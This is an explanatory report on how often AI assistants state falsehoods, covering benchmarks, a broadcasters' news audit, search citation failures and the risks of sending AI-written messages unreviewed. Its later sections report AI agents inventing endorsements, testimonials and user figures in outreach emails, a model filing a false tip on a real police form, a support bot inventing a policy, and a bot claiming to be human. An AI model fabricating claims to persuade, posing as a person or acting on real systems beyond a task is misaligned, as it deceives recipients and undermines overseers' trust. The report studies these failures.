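Unprompted expressions of doubt may be even less reliable, because a model can learn them as a matter of style. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) studied a model of Classical Chinese that had only been pretrained. A standard measure of how unexpected a text is to a model was 2.4 times higher for invented historical events than for real ones, so the model's probabilities did distinguish them. Yet the model expressed uncertainty more often on questions whose answers it had learned than on those it had not. Such expressions are often a rhetorical convention in classical texts, and the model had copied it. Modern assistants are trained differently, but ChatGPT also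 attached a polite caveat about context to its made-up meaning for PGGB.

An assistant's stated confidence can still help a company decide which replies to check first, since replies with lower stated confidence tend to have more errors. But it is a poor basis for deciding which replies to send unchecked. If stated confidence runs 20 points too high, a rule that sends every reply above 75% will include replies just over the cutoff that are right only about 55% of the time.

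## How often current assistants are wrong, from memory and with web search

The best models now recall far more obscure facts than models did a year ago, but the top scorer on one demanding test still gives a wrong answer to about one question in eight. Web search prevents many of these errors but introduces others, such as repeating a joke from a web page as fact or citing an article that does not support the answer.

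### Answers from memory

Jackson and colleagues built the AA-Omniscience benchmark by having a program based on GPT-5 write questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. Each question has one short answer. The program then revised or discarded unclear questions. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" could have several answers, so the final version specifies a 2020 decision of the Privy Council, a court in London.

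Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer, so many concern niche facts. One is which Arkansas county contained the farm at issue in the 1963 case *Loveless v. Diehl*. All the questions come from published sources, not from private documents such as a firm's internal price list.

Some of the questions are public, so a developer could train a model on them. If this were common, models would do better on the public questions than on the private ones. When Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1 in October 2026, the average difference across 86 models was only 0.2 points.

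The table compares four results from the first version with the leading result on version 1.1. The shares of wrong answers are approximate because they are calculated from the published accuracy figures and the hallucination rates or net scores.

| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | AA hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | Nov 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
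| Grok 4 | Nov 2025 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Nov 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | −6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | v1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 67 |

In November 2025, no model got more than 39% of the questions right. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the best accuracy on the first version, at 57%, according to Artificial Analysis. Fable's 79% comes from a version that leaves out the questions models had largely mastered, so the table probably understates the improvement.

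Fable has a higher AA hallucination rate than Haiku 4.5 but answers a much smaller share of all questions wrongly, because its rate is calculated only from the 21 questions in 100 that it did not get right. The published scores are whole numbers, so its AA rate could be anywhere between about 51% and 63%.

Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest AA rates on version 1.1, about 4%. A model's share of wrong answers cannot be higher than its AA rate, so each of them answered at most about 4% of the questions wrongly, a third of Fable's share. However, they must also have answered fewer questions correctly. A model with a 4% rate and 70% accuracy would have a net score of about 69 and lead the ranking, but neither Gemini model is in the top three, where the lowest score is 64. Their accuracy is therefore at most about 66%, so they abstained or answered only partially on at least a third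 of the questions.

The Gemini models look safer for a company that sends replies without review, as long as someone can handle the questions they decline. A researcher who checks every answer would find Fable more useful. A model with a low AA rate isn't necessarily useful, though. LFM3-1.7B ranked third with 8%, and its name suggests it has only 1.7 billion parameters. Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy rises with size, so a model that small probably declines most questions.

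The ranking also depends on the subject. In the November 2025 test, Claude Opus 4.1 had the best net score in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, while GPT-5.1 led in business and Grok 4 in health and science. All the questions were in English and many came from American and British sources, so the scores may not apply to a firm that answers customers in Polish about Polish law.

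### How readily models abstain

*SimpleQA Verified* is Google's selection of 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, with a corrected answer key and a better balance of topics. Epoch AI, a research group, runs it on new models and reports the share of questions they answer correctly. Its results show how much a model's default willingness to answer can affect its score.

Until August 2026, Epoch AI gave models only the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 64%, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A low score could therefore reflect either gaps in a model's knowledge or a tendency to decline. Epoch AI now adds an instruction that begins "This is a guessing game, not a test" and asks for a single best guess. The models it retested had declined an average of 15% of questions without the instruction, and declined under 1% with it.

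The new scores measure what models know more accurately, but they are a worse guide to how often models mislead people. A model that scores 70% under these instructions answers nearly all of the other 30% incorrectly, although it might have declined many of those questions in an ordinary conversation. GPT-5-mini also almost stopped abstaining when Kalai and colleagues told it to guess. A company that tells its assistant to always give the customer an answer might unintentionally make it abstain less, too.

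Models may be more willing to guess about obscure subjects than about nonexistent ones. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models with short questions about artworks by little-known artists in local galleries and about research papers with fewer than 50 citations. It also included the same kinds of question about made-up artworks and papers. The models abstained more often on the made-up items and gave more false answers about the real ones.

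Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure subjects appear at least a little in the training data, so a guess about them has some chance of being right. Their result also fits Anthropic's finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku answers when a name seems familiar. Their result suggests that tests with invented subjects may overstate how cautious models are about a real but minor official or a small firm.

### From test questions to ordinary use

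Benchmark designers prefer questions that models get wrong, because a test that every model passes is no use for comparing them. This preference raises the error rate. Suppose a model gets 100 of 2,000 everyday questions wrong, or 5%. If a designer keeps those 100 and only 100 of the others, the model will get half of the resulting test wrong. The questions in SimpleQA Verified went through this kind of selection, first against GPT-4 and later, in part, against GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

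Developers can measure errors in real conversations, which outsiders cannot see. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the August 2025 launch of GPT-5, gives these figures for ChatGPT with web search:

| Model | Wrong claims | Replies with a major false claim | Correct claims per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
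| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

A typical GPT-5-thinking reply made seven or eight claims. If each had an independent 4.5% chance of being wrong, about 29% of replies would contain at least one error. Only 4.8% of replies contained a major error, so most of the wrong claims must have been minor or concentrated in a few replies.

AIgazine reports later OpenAI figures for prompts meant to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, 0.8% of claims were wrong and 5.8% of replies contained a major error. For GPT-5 Thinking, the rates were 1.1% and 7.3%. OpenAI had also reported both rates for GPT-5 Thinking in August. The new rate for claims is about a quarter of the August one, while the new rate for replies is about 50% higher. OpenAI must have changed the prompts or the way it counted errors, so these figures can be used to compare models within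 one test but not to track error rates between tests.

Error rates can be even lower on well-documented subjects. In OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, GPT-5-thinking was wrong on about 1% of claims in two tests of long answers, LongFact and FActScore. Fan and colleagues point out that tests like LongFact use topics the web covers extensively.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) assessed hallucinations using cases that users had flagged. Such cases are useful for comparing a new model with an old one on known failures. But users usually flag a reply because something seems wrong with it, so errors should be more common in these cases than in ordinary traffic. The sample also misses any errors that users did not notice.

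A particular business could still see a higher error rate than OpenAI's averages for real traffic. Many ChatGPT requests involve no obscure facts, but customers who write to a small firm ask about its prices, stock and refund terms, which are nearly all niche or recent facts. Unless the firm gives the model documents that contain the answers, the model's error rate could be closer to the benchmark figures than to OpenAI's averages.

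### An audit of news answers

An assistant with web search writes a query, reads the pages it retrieves, and writes an answer with citations. This works well when a question has one short, published answer. Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5-thinking with search, while in Kalai and colleagues' test, GPT-5 got about half of the questions right from memory. About 3% of SimpleQA's own answers are estimated to be wrong, which leaves little room for higher scores.

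Assistants did much worse on news. In late May and early June 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC organised an audit by 22 broadcasters in 18 countries. The broadcasters put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and journalists rated the answers. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports at least one significant problem in 45% of the 2,709 answers to these questions. Sourcing was a significant problem in 31% of answers, accuracy in 20% and missing context in 14%.

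Gemini raised the overall figure considerably. It had significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity, so the average without Gemini would be about 34%. Most of the difference came from sourcing problems, which affected 72% of Gemini's answers and 15% to 24% of the others'. All four assistants had accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of their answers. The accuracy figure is therefore the better measure of how often they gave false information about the news.

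The broadcasters' wording may have made sourcing look worse than it is in ordinary use. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which few people would include. The broadcasters also have a stake in the result, since assistants compete with them for readers and they want more control over how AI companies use their work. Still, many of the errors are easy to confirm, such as naming a former chancellor as the current one.

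Answers were worst on recent and changing events. Leaving sourcing aside, 47% of answers about the death toll of that year's earthquake in Myanmar had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

These figures are now a historical baseline, since ChatGPT was running GPT-4o and Gemini was running 2.5 Flash, both now several generations old. Assistants were already improving. In the BBC's part of the audit, 37% of answers had a significant problem, down from 51% in its tests about six months earlier, and significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* mentions plans to find ways of repeating the research regularly, but Advanced Television was still quoting the 2025 figures when the EBU called for stricter rules on AI in July 2026. Meanwhile, 10% of people in the Reuters Institute's 2026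 survey used chatbots for news, up from 7% a year earlier.

### Choosing what to search for and what to trust

Search can go wrong before the assistant opens a page, because the model must first identify that a search is needed and then write a sensible query. Jackson and colleagues argue that searching well takes prior knowledge, since a model that cannot interpret an acronym in the question cannot search for it efficiently. They add that a model that misjudges the limits of its knowledge may not use its search tool when it needs to.

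Gemini may have made this mistake when the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked "Who is the Pope?" in late May 2025. It named Francis, who had died in April. It gave no link and suggested looking on the broadcaster's website. The audit does not show whether Gemini ran a search, but the reply looks like an answer from memory.

An assistant that searches the web may still pick an outdated page. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was underway in Oxford, citing a 2006 article. The article was presumably accurate when it came out, so checking the answer against it would have revealed the error only if the checker noticed the date.

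Assistants also retrieve pages that were never reliable. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a satirical radio segment as if it were news. Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (September 2026) reported that the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders had found chatbots drawing on sanctioned Russian state media.

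A false page can have more influence when its subject is obscure, because few accurate pages may exist to contradict it. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her colleagues tested this with an invented disease called bixonimania, which supposedly affected the eyes after computer use. In early 2024 they uploaded two fake studies to a preprint server, a site where researchers post papers before peer review. Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet* reports that the studies listed the University of Fellowship of the Ring and the Galactic Triad as funders.

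Within weeks of the appearance of fake studies on an invented disease, bixonimania, major AI systems were describing it as real, according to a report in *Nature* quoted in London Freelance's *Do not fall for 'AI summaries'*. Developers rarely train and release a new model that quickly, so the assistants probably found the studies by searching the web. Other researchers later cited the studies in peer-reviewed articles, so later searches could find more apparent support for the disease.

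London Freelance also describes people who got AI summaries to repeat nonsense about very obscure subjects by writing a single Reddit post. One post answered the question "Why do the Japanese like their buns askew?" and ended by admitting that its author had made it all up.

Search also helps less when a false claim is new and nobody has corrected it yet. From February 2026, the British fact-checker Full Fact asked Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and three Gemini models neutral questions about claims shortly before it published articles on them, and again afterwards. In the first five months it recorded 39 major errors, 33 before its articles appeared and six afterwards. Some chatbots corrected themselves by citing the new article. Others did not, including two Gemini models that continued to present an AI-generated picture of Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II moon mission. Grok corrected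 one false claim about New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then said he was not the mayor.

Full Fact does not say how many answers it checked, so its results don't give an error rate. Of the 33 earlier errors, 27 concerned images or videos, so the test is weak evidence about written facts. Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer service, and said its consumer website consistently debunked the same claims. OpenAI raised a similar objection and added that some prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. These objections are good reasons not to apply the results to people using the chatbots' own apps. They matter less for a company that builds automated replies, since it would normally use the same developer services and might well keep an older model running.

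### Reading the pages and writing the answer

A model can find the right page and still misread it. Copilot told NOS that Francis was the current pope and, in the same answer, that he had died on 21 April. Gemini told the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT that Donald Trump's tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to certain goods, including items related to fentanyl. According to the White House page it cited, the tariffs were a punishment for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking.

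Stories that develop over several days are harder for assistants because each article is accurate only as of the day it appeared. The Finnish broadcaster Yle noticed that assistants often combined articles from different dates into one misleading account. A customer-service assistant could make the same mistake if it found a firm's old and new price lists and took some prices from each.

Assistants also misquoted their sources. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quote, 12% had significant problems with the quote's accuracy. When the BBC asked why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, Perplexity presented two quotes that appear to be made up. In a third, it changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions". The meaning is similar, but a company that sent the altered quote to a journalist would be misquoting a real person.

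An assistant should tell the user when a search finds nothing useful, but assistants in the audit declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%. The EBU also cites NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, which found that the share of its questions that chatbots declined fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later, as they gained web search. A search nearly always returns something, and a model may answer from pages that are only loosely related to the question.

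An assistant can also reject a true premise. Yle asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, after two of them had spent about nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. Gemini replied that no astronauts had been stuck and suggested the user might be thinking of a science-fiction film. It gave the Portuguese broadcaster RTP a very similar answer without sources.

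Fan and colleagues measured how much web search reduces these failures in longer conversations. Each conversation starts with one of 950 questions about law, medicine, research papers or programming, followed by two questions written by another model. The tested model must cite a source for each factual claim. Outside programming, a checking program looks up each cited source, reading the full text where it can, and marks a claim as a hallucination if the source is wrong or does not support it. In programming, it looks for errors such as commands that do not exist. With search, Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate fell from 60% to 30%, and GPT-5.2-thinking's fell from 54% to 38%.

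The results for questions about research papers show which part of the problem search solved.

| Model | Search | Citation wrong | Claim not supported by source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | No | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | Yes | 6.4% | 51.6% |

With search, the models nearly always cited a real paper with the correct details, but about half of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims still went beyond what the paper supported. Fan and colleagues attribute this partly to many papers being available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. A model that can't open a paper has only the title and perhaps a summary, and may guess the rest.

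Search did not help with every subject. With search, Opus 4.5's error rate in programming rose from 26% to 29%, and GPT-5.2-thinking's in law rose from 34% to 36%, though differences this small could be due to chance. Errors also carried over from one reply to the next, because the model's earlier replies are part of its input. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later.

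The 30% and 38% rates measure whether the cited papers support the claims, not whether the claims are true. A claim can be true even if the cited paper does not support it. A false claim can also pass the check, as would an accurate summary of one of the bixonimania papers, because the paper exists and supports the claim. The checking program also agreed with human reviewers about whether a paper supported a claim only about 88% of the time.

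### Citations that do not support the answer

An assistant's citations often don't let the reader check its answer. ChatGPT gave Yle two citations for its answer that Francis was still pope, and one was the Wikipedia page about Yle.

The most detailed evidence on this problem concerns Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above many search results. At the request of the *New York Times*, the AI company Oumi typed SimpleQA questions into Google and collected the summaries and the passages they cited. Oumi used GPT-5 to check whether each summary answered the question correctly, and its own model to check whether the cited passages supported every claim in the summary. It ran the test in late 2025, when Gemini 2 generated the summaries, and again in early 2026, after Google switched to Gemini 3.

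The second round produced 1,609 summaries that Oumi could assess. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports that about 91% contained the correct answer. Only 39% were both correct and fully supported by their citations. Another 52% were correct but included at least one claim that the cited passages did not support.

Web search seems to have reduced errors. In Kalai and colleagues' test, Gemini 3 Pro got 28% of SimpleQA's questions wrong from memory, compared with about 9% for Google's Gemini 3 search summaries. The comparison is rough because Google may use a different version of Gemini 3 for its summaries, and Oumi could assess only some of the questions.

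Oumi also compared results for the 158 questions it could assess in both rounds. Correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, but answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. Answers that were correct but included an unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%. The Decoder reports the 37% and 56% as shares of correct answers, but they are shares of all 158 summaries. Among correct answers alone, the share with an unsupported claim rose from about 42% to about 60%.

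Google said the study had "serious holes" and that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. If roughly 3% of the answer key is faulty, those errors could explain up to about a third of the wrong answers. The objection about what people search for is also fair, because The Decoder's estimate of millions of wrong answers an hour assumes that Google fails on ordinary searches as often as on questions OpenAI chose to be difficult.

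Neither objection has much bearing on the citations, but Webb acknowledges a weakness that does. Oumi checked claims only against the passages that Google had highlighted, and Gemini may have relied on other parts of the page or on pages it did not cite, so some of the unsupported claims may have had a source. The study also did not check whether the additional claims were true, so a summary that gave the right date could count as correct even if it got something else wrong.

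Many readers never find out whether a citation supports the answer. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links.

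## What happens when models send messages without review

Someone who asks a chatbot a question can follow its links or ask again, but the recipient of a company's email may not know that a language model wrote it. The recipient also probably knows less about the company's affairs than its staff do, which makes errors harder for them to notice.

### Questions only the sender can answer

People usually write to an organisation to ask something they can't easily look up, such as whether an order has shipped or why a service failed last night. Many of the answers are private as well as obscure or recent, so they aren't in the model's training data or on the web, and the organisation has to give the model the right records.

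Sometimes the records don't contain the answer either. In April 2025 the AI coding assistant Cursor began logging users out when they switched between devices. Users who emailed customer support got a reply from "Sam", an AI system. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Sam called the logouts expected behaviour under a new login policy. The policy did not exist, but eWeek quotes the email as describing "one device per subscription as a core security feature".

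Cofounder Michael Truell apologised on Reddit and wrote that the company was investigating a bug. Sam may therefore have answered before anyone at the company knew the cause. Sam should have said that support did not know yet and would find out.

Claims about individual firms are also hard for outsiders to check. The vendor Empirank checked claims about 182 businesses that OpenAI's system had recommended (Rijo, 2026, *1 in 9 businesses OpenAI recommended carried a wrong claim, audit finds*). It found 24 incorrect claims, which affected about one business in nine, and could not confirm another 479, so the true number of errors could be much higher. The audit covers recommendations to shoppers, though, and a firm's own assistant could do better if it had access to the firm's records.

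### How errors add up

A message that makes many claims has many chances to be wrong. If each of *n* claims has a probability *p* of being false, and the errors are independent, the probability that every claim is true is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one error is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Error rate per claim | 5 claims | 15 claims | 40 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 7% | 18% |
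| 2% | 10% | 26% | 55% |
| 5% | 23% | 54% | 87% |

A reply that confirms a delivery date makes only a few claims, but a letter about a disputed bill could easily make 15. At an error rate of 2% per claim, about a quarter of such letters would contain an error. At 0.5%, a firm that sent 200 such letters a day would still send about 14 with errors each day. Keeping the share of letters with errors below 1% would require an error rate of no more than about one claim in 1,500.

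Errors often cluster, which lowers the number of faulty letters. For example, an assistant that confuses a customer's subscription with a different one may get the price, the renewal date and the refund period all wrong. The average is still 0.3 errors per letter (15 × 2%), but if errors always came in threes, 10% of letters would be faulty instead of 26%. If the claims in each letter were either all true or all false, only 2% of letters would be faulty, but every claim in them would be wrong.

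Errors can also cluster by subject. Suppose 90% of a firm's letters concern well-documented matters, with an error rate of 0.5% per claim, and the other 10% concern obscure ones, with a rate of 15.5%. The average is still 2% per claim, but now about 16% of letters contain an error, and nearly 60% of those faulty letters concern obscure matters. The firm could avoid most of its faulty letters by having staff write the ones about obscure matters, if it can identify them in advance.

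The same error can also appear in many messages. Huang and colleagues found that most of the confident errors they studied recurred when they asked the question again. An assistant might send thousands of correct replies and then, after a price change, give the old price to every customer who asks. A low average error rate would not reassure a firm much if the year's errors all came in one week and concerned the same product.

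### Why recipients rarely catch the error

An invented policy sent through a company's own channel carries the same authority as a real one, as PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) points out. A customer may doubt a false claim on an unfamiliar website, but the same claim from the firm's support address seems to come from people who ought to know. Customers usually check a company's policy by asking the company, and this customer has already done that.

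The recipient also has only the wording of the email to judge how uncertain the model was. A correction may come too late for someone who has already bought a plane ticket because of a wrong reply.

Anthropic's assistant Claude can now send, answer and forward Gmail messages without the user's approval if the user turns that option on, according to the OECD's AI-generated entry *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Autonomous Gmail Email Sending, Raising Potential Risks*. The entry classifies the feature as a hazard because it could plausibly cause harm, but lists no incidents.

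### The AI Village emails

False statements also get into documents that a person was supposed to check. In the AI Village, the models sent their emails themselves, without that check. The AI Village is a public experiment that the non-profit Sage has run since April 2025. It uses AI agents, which are models that can operate a computer to carry out tasks. Each agent has its own machine and internet access, and the agents share a group chat. Sage gives them open-ended goals and lets them work for hours a day.

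Over two weeks in 2025, four Claude models (Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 4.5) tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Tekofsky, writing from inside the project, reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that most of the emails contained factual errors or fabrications. The models also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached a person.

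The Claude agents sent the first batch of emails while working on the goal of reducing global poverty. They wrote to charities to promote an online tool, built by Opus 4.1, for checking whether someone qualifies for benefits. Only one charity, Heifer International, answered. Two of its representatives replied separately, one to Opus 4.1 and one to Sonnet 4.5, and both declined.

Opus 4.1 interpreted Heifer's reply correctly, but Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that the charity had "politely declined but engaged with our outreach", and took this as a sign that Heifer had reviewed the tool. According to Tekofsky, Heifer had only written that it couldn't accept the request and that its selection procedure was complex. Sonnet 4.5 then told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but also "validated" it, and that they could use this as "social proof".

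The claim grew over the following emails. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable, and told another charity, GiveDirectly, that Heifer had tested the tool's loading speed. OpenAI's o3, another agent in the Village, had actually run that test. Sonnet 4.5 later credited the testing to a senior director. Haiku 4.5 claimed that Heifer had fully adopted the tool and made up one or two other charities that it said were about to do the same. Sonnet 3.7 added that Heifer had praised the tool's potential for addiction recovery programmes.

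Even Opus 4.1 eventually described the tool as "Heifer International validated and deploying globally". The notes it carried from one step to the next contained both Sonnet 4.5's claim of social proof and Heifer's refusal. Tekofsky found no statement in the agents' written reasoning that they intended to lie or exaggerate, and suggests that the models held contradictory beliefs without noticing.

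The second batch promoted a daily puzzle game, a clone of the *New York Times* game Connections, to journalists and podcast hosts. This time the false claims did not start with a misread refusal. Most of the agents were accurate at first and began making false claims after 5 to 10 emails, but Sonnet 4.5 began by claiming to have followed one host's channel "for years". Haiku 4.5 wrote that major healthcare organisations had deployed the game, and Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers used it as a warm-up activity. Sonnet 3.7 made up testimonials from teachers. The agents also invented user numbers, and in its reasoning for one such email, an agent listed growth figures "to demonstrate relevance".

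Other companies' models sent far fewer emails. GPT-5 sent seven, which contained the Heifer claim and other invented endorsements. Gemini 2.5 Pro also sent seven, all accurate. This is weak evidence that Gemini is more reliable, since several Claude agents had also written accurate emails at first. A model that put errors in 35% of its emails would still have about a 5% chance of writing seven accurate emails in a row.

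The software developer Simon Willison found that Sage had given the agents the goal of doing random acts of kindness for Christmas Day 2025. A Claude agent sent an unsolicited thank-you email to Rob Pike, co-creator of the programming language Go, who was furious. According to the project's own summary, quoted by the open-source news site It's FOSS, hundreds of emails went to famous programmers, and Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum also complained. They seem to have objected to getting such emails at all, so checking the facts in them would not have prevented the complaints. Tekofsky notes that the project has since told its agents not to send unsolicited emails.

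### Missing knowledge and embellishment

The made-up addresses look like ordinary hallucinations about niche facts. A good directory or a rule limiting agents to listed contacts would have prevented most of these errors.

Opus 4.1 had the refusal in its notes but turned it into an endorsement, so missing knowledge does not explain that error. It does not explain the testimonials either. If no teacher had praised the game, there was no true testimonial to find, and the honest choice was to leave testimonials out. These inventions all made the emails more persuasive, which suggests that the agents were embellishing to achieve their goal.

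Some claims involved both problems. Haiku 4.5 had some basis for writing that Heifer approved of the tool, because it had Sonnet 4.5's mistaken account of Heifer's reply. But its claim that Heifer had fully adopted the tool went well beyond that account. The formula for independent errors fits the Village poorly because one misreading spread through dozens of emails, and the error rate rose as the agents wrote more of them.

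Haiku 4.5 later fabricated a claim with potentially more serious consequences. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that on 18 July 2026 the model filled in a tip form on the Philadelphia police's website for unsolved murders. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." A language model cannot have seen anyone there, so more information about the case would not have made the statement true.

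Anthropic had set the model to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, so it was not trying to help a murder inquiry. Its instructions, which ABC News quotes, ruled out logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal data and any destructive submission, but not filling in ordinary forms. The model filled in a real form with sample text that would have been harmless in a test environment.

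The police department's system marked the tip as spam, so it never reached the homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, ten weeks later, and told the police on 7 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. The police called the delay unacceptable. Both positions are reasonable, because the impact was small but depended on a spam filter that Anthropic did not control.

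Tests of short factual questions do not measure this kind of embellishment. A model might sensibly decline to answer when asked for a minor official's birthday, yet still invent a satisfied customer when writing a sales email. An organisation choosing a model for outreach would need to test it on dozens of consecutive outreach messages, with the same notes and goals it will have in use.

### An event organiser and a press contact

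Successful cases can be hard to interpret too. OpenClaw Manchester's website (2026) advertised a technology meetup on 1 April 2026 as "organised and co-ordinated entirely by Gaskell", an agent running on OpenClaw software. The event had a hotel venue, five human speakers and three sponsors. If Gaskell had arranged all this through messages that nobody reviewed, it would be good evidence that an agent can handle dozens of exchanges with outsiders.

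The website does not establish that, because it does not identify who approved the invitations, the sponsorship requests or the venue booking. People may have checked every message, or none. The website also promoted an event whose main attraction was its AI organiser, which was a reason to play down any human help. A full programme does not show that Gaskell's messages were accurate either, since a speaker might accept an invitation that contains errors. The only clear case of unreviewed output on the agenda was a session in which Gaskell would answer the audience's questions live, and everyone there would have known that an AI was answering.

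In late November 2025, Adelaide Miller, a business reporter at the Australian broadcaster ABC, emailed questions to Aavegotchi, a cryptocurrency game company, for a story about children playing such games. Miller (2026) recounts in *AI hallucinations and the dilemma of false or misleading information* that a detailed response arrived in under 10 seconds from "Alex Rivera", the company's community liaison. She asked whether Rivera was an AI. A second reply, signed "Alex (real human)", came within 10 seconds and insisted that a human member of the team had written the first one.

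Rivera offered a phone call, but the number rang unanswered. Rivera then claimed to have just stepped out for a coffee, and later wrote that it felt terrible that the connection kept failing. When Miller asked for a manager, Rivera gave her an email address, but mail to it bounced. Miller quoted Rivera in her article as the company's spokesperson because nobody else was available.

Miller concluded from the speed of the replies that Rivera was a chatbot. She is very likely right, since no one can read a set of questions and write a detailed response in 10 seconds, but she does not report any confirmation from the company. The source of the false identity is less clear. The model may have generated it when she asked, or someone at the company may have instructed the model to pose as a person named Alex Rivera. In the second case, the company's deception would be the main fault, and a more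 truthful model might have helped only by refusing the instruction.

Nicholas Davis, a professor at the University of Technology Sydney, told Miller that companies often use such systems to get a "nullifying response" to the customer instead of solving the problem. If so, an assistant can do what its owner wants without helping the person it writes to. Each of Rivera's invented excuses kept the conversation going without producing anyone who could answer for the company.

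### Who is responsible for an automated reply

The best-known decision on this question is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about the airline's reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date.

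The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, which excluded requests made after travel. Moffatt bought tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied for the reduced fare within a week, and spent months trying to get a partial refund. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a settlement.

The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline made it negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this reliance caused a loss. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers found that Moffatt had proved all five.

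Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

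The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was on another page. Rivers replied that Air Canada had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another, or why the page was inherently more trustworthy than the chatbot. He rejected a defence based on contract terms because the airline had not supplied the relevant ones. He ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

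Vonk (2026), in *When your agent promises something that is not true*, sums up the ruling as "What your agent says, you said," which goes further than the tribunal did. Under the tribunal's reasoning, a company is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care and the customer reasonably relied on the answer. Air Canada provided no information about the nature of its chatbot, so Rivers did not need to decide how much testing or supervision would have been enough. A company that could show careful testing might have a better defence.

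The decision also has limited legal weight. Business Law Today acknowledges that it did not come from a court, but still considers it a useful reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) calls the decision an incremental development of the law, which had previously dealt with pre-programmed automated tools.

Air Canada's chatbot may have given Moffatt a wrong answer that a person had written into a script, although many accounts, including those by Vonk and PYMNTS, describe the answer as an AI invention. The tribunal defined the chatbot only as an automated system that responds to a user's input, and Moffatt used it 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The case is therefore useful evidence about who is liable for a wrong automated reply, but it may not be an example of a language model hallucinating.

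Regulators have taken a similar position on responsibility. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors. According to Vonk, companies in the European Union have had to make clear since 2 August 2026 when a person is dealing with an AI system. An AI reply signed "real human" would probably break that rule. Larger companies face a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of global turnover, whichever is higher.

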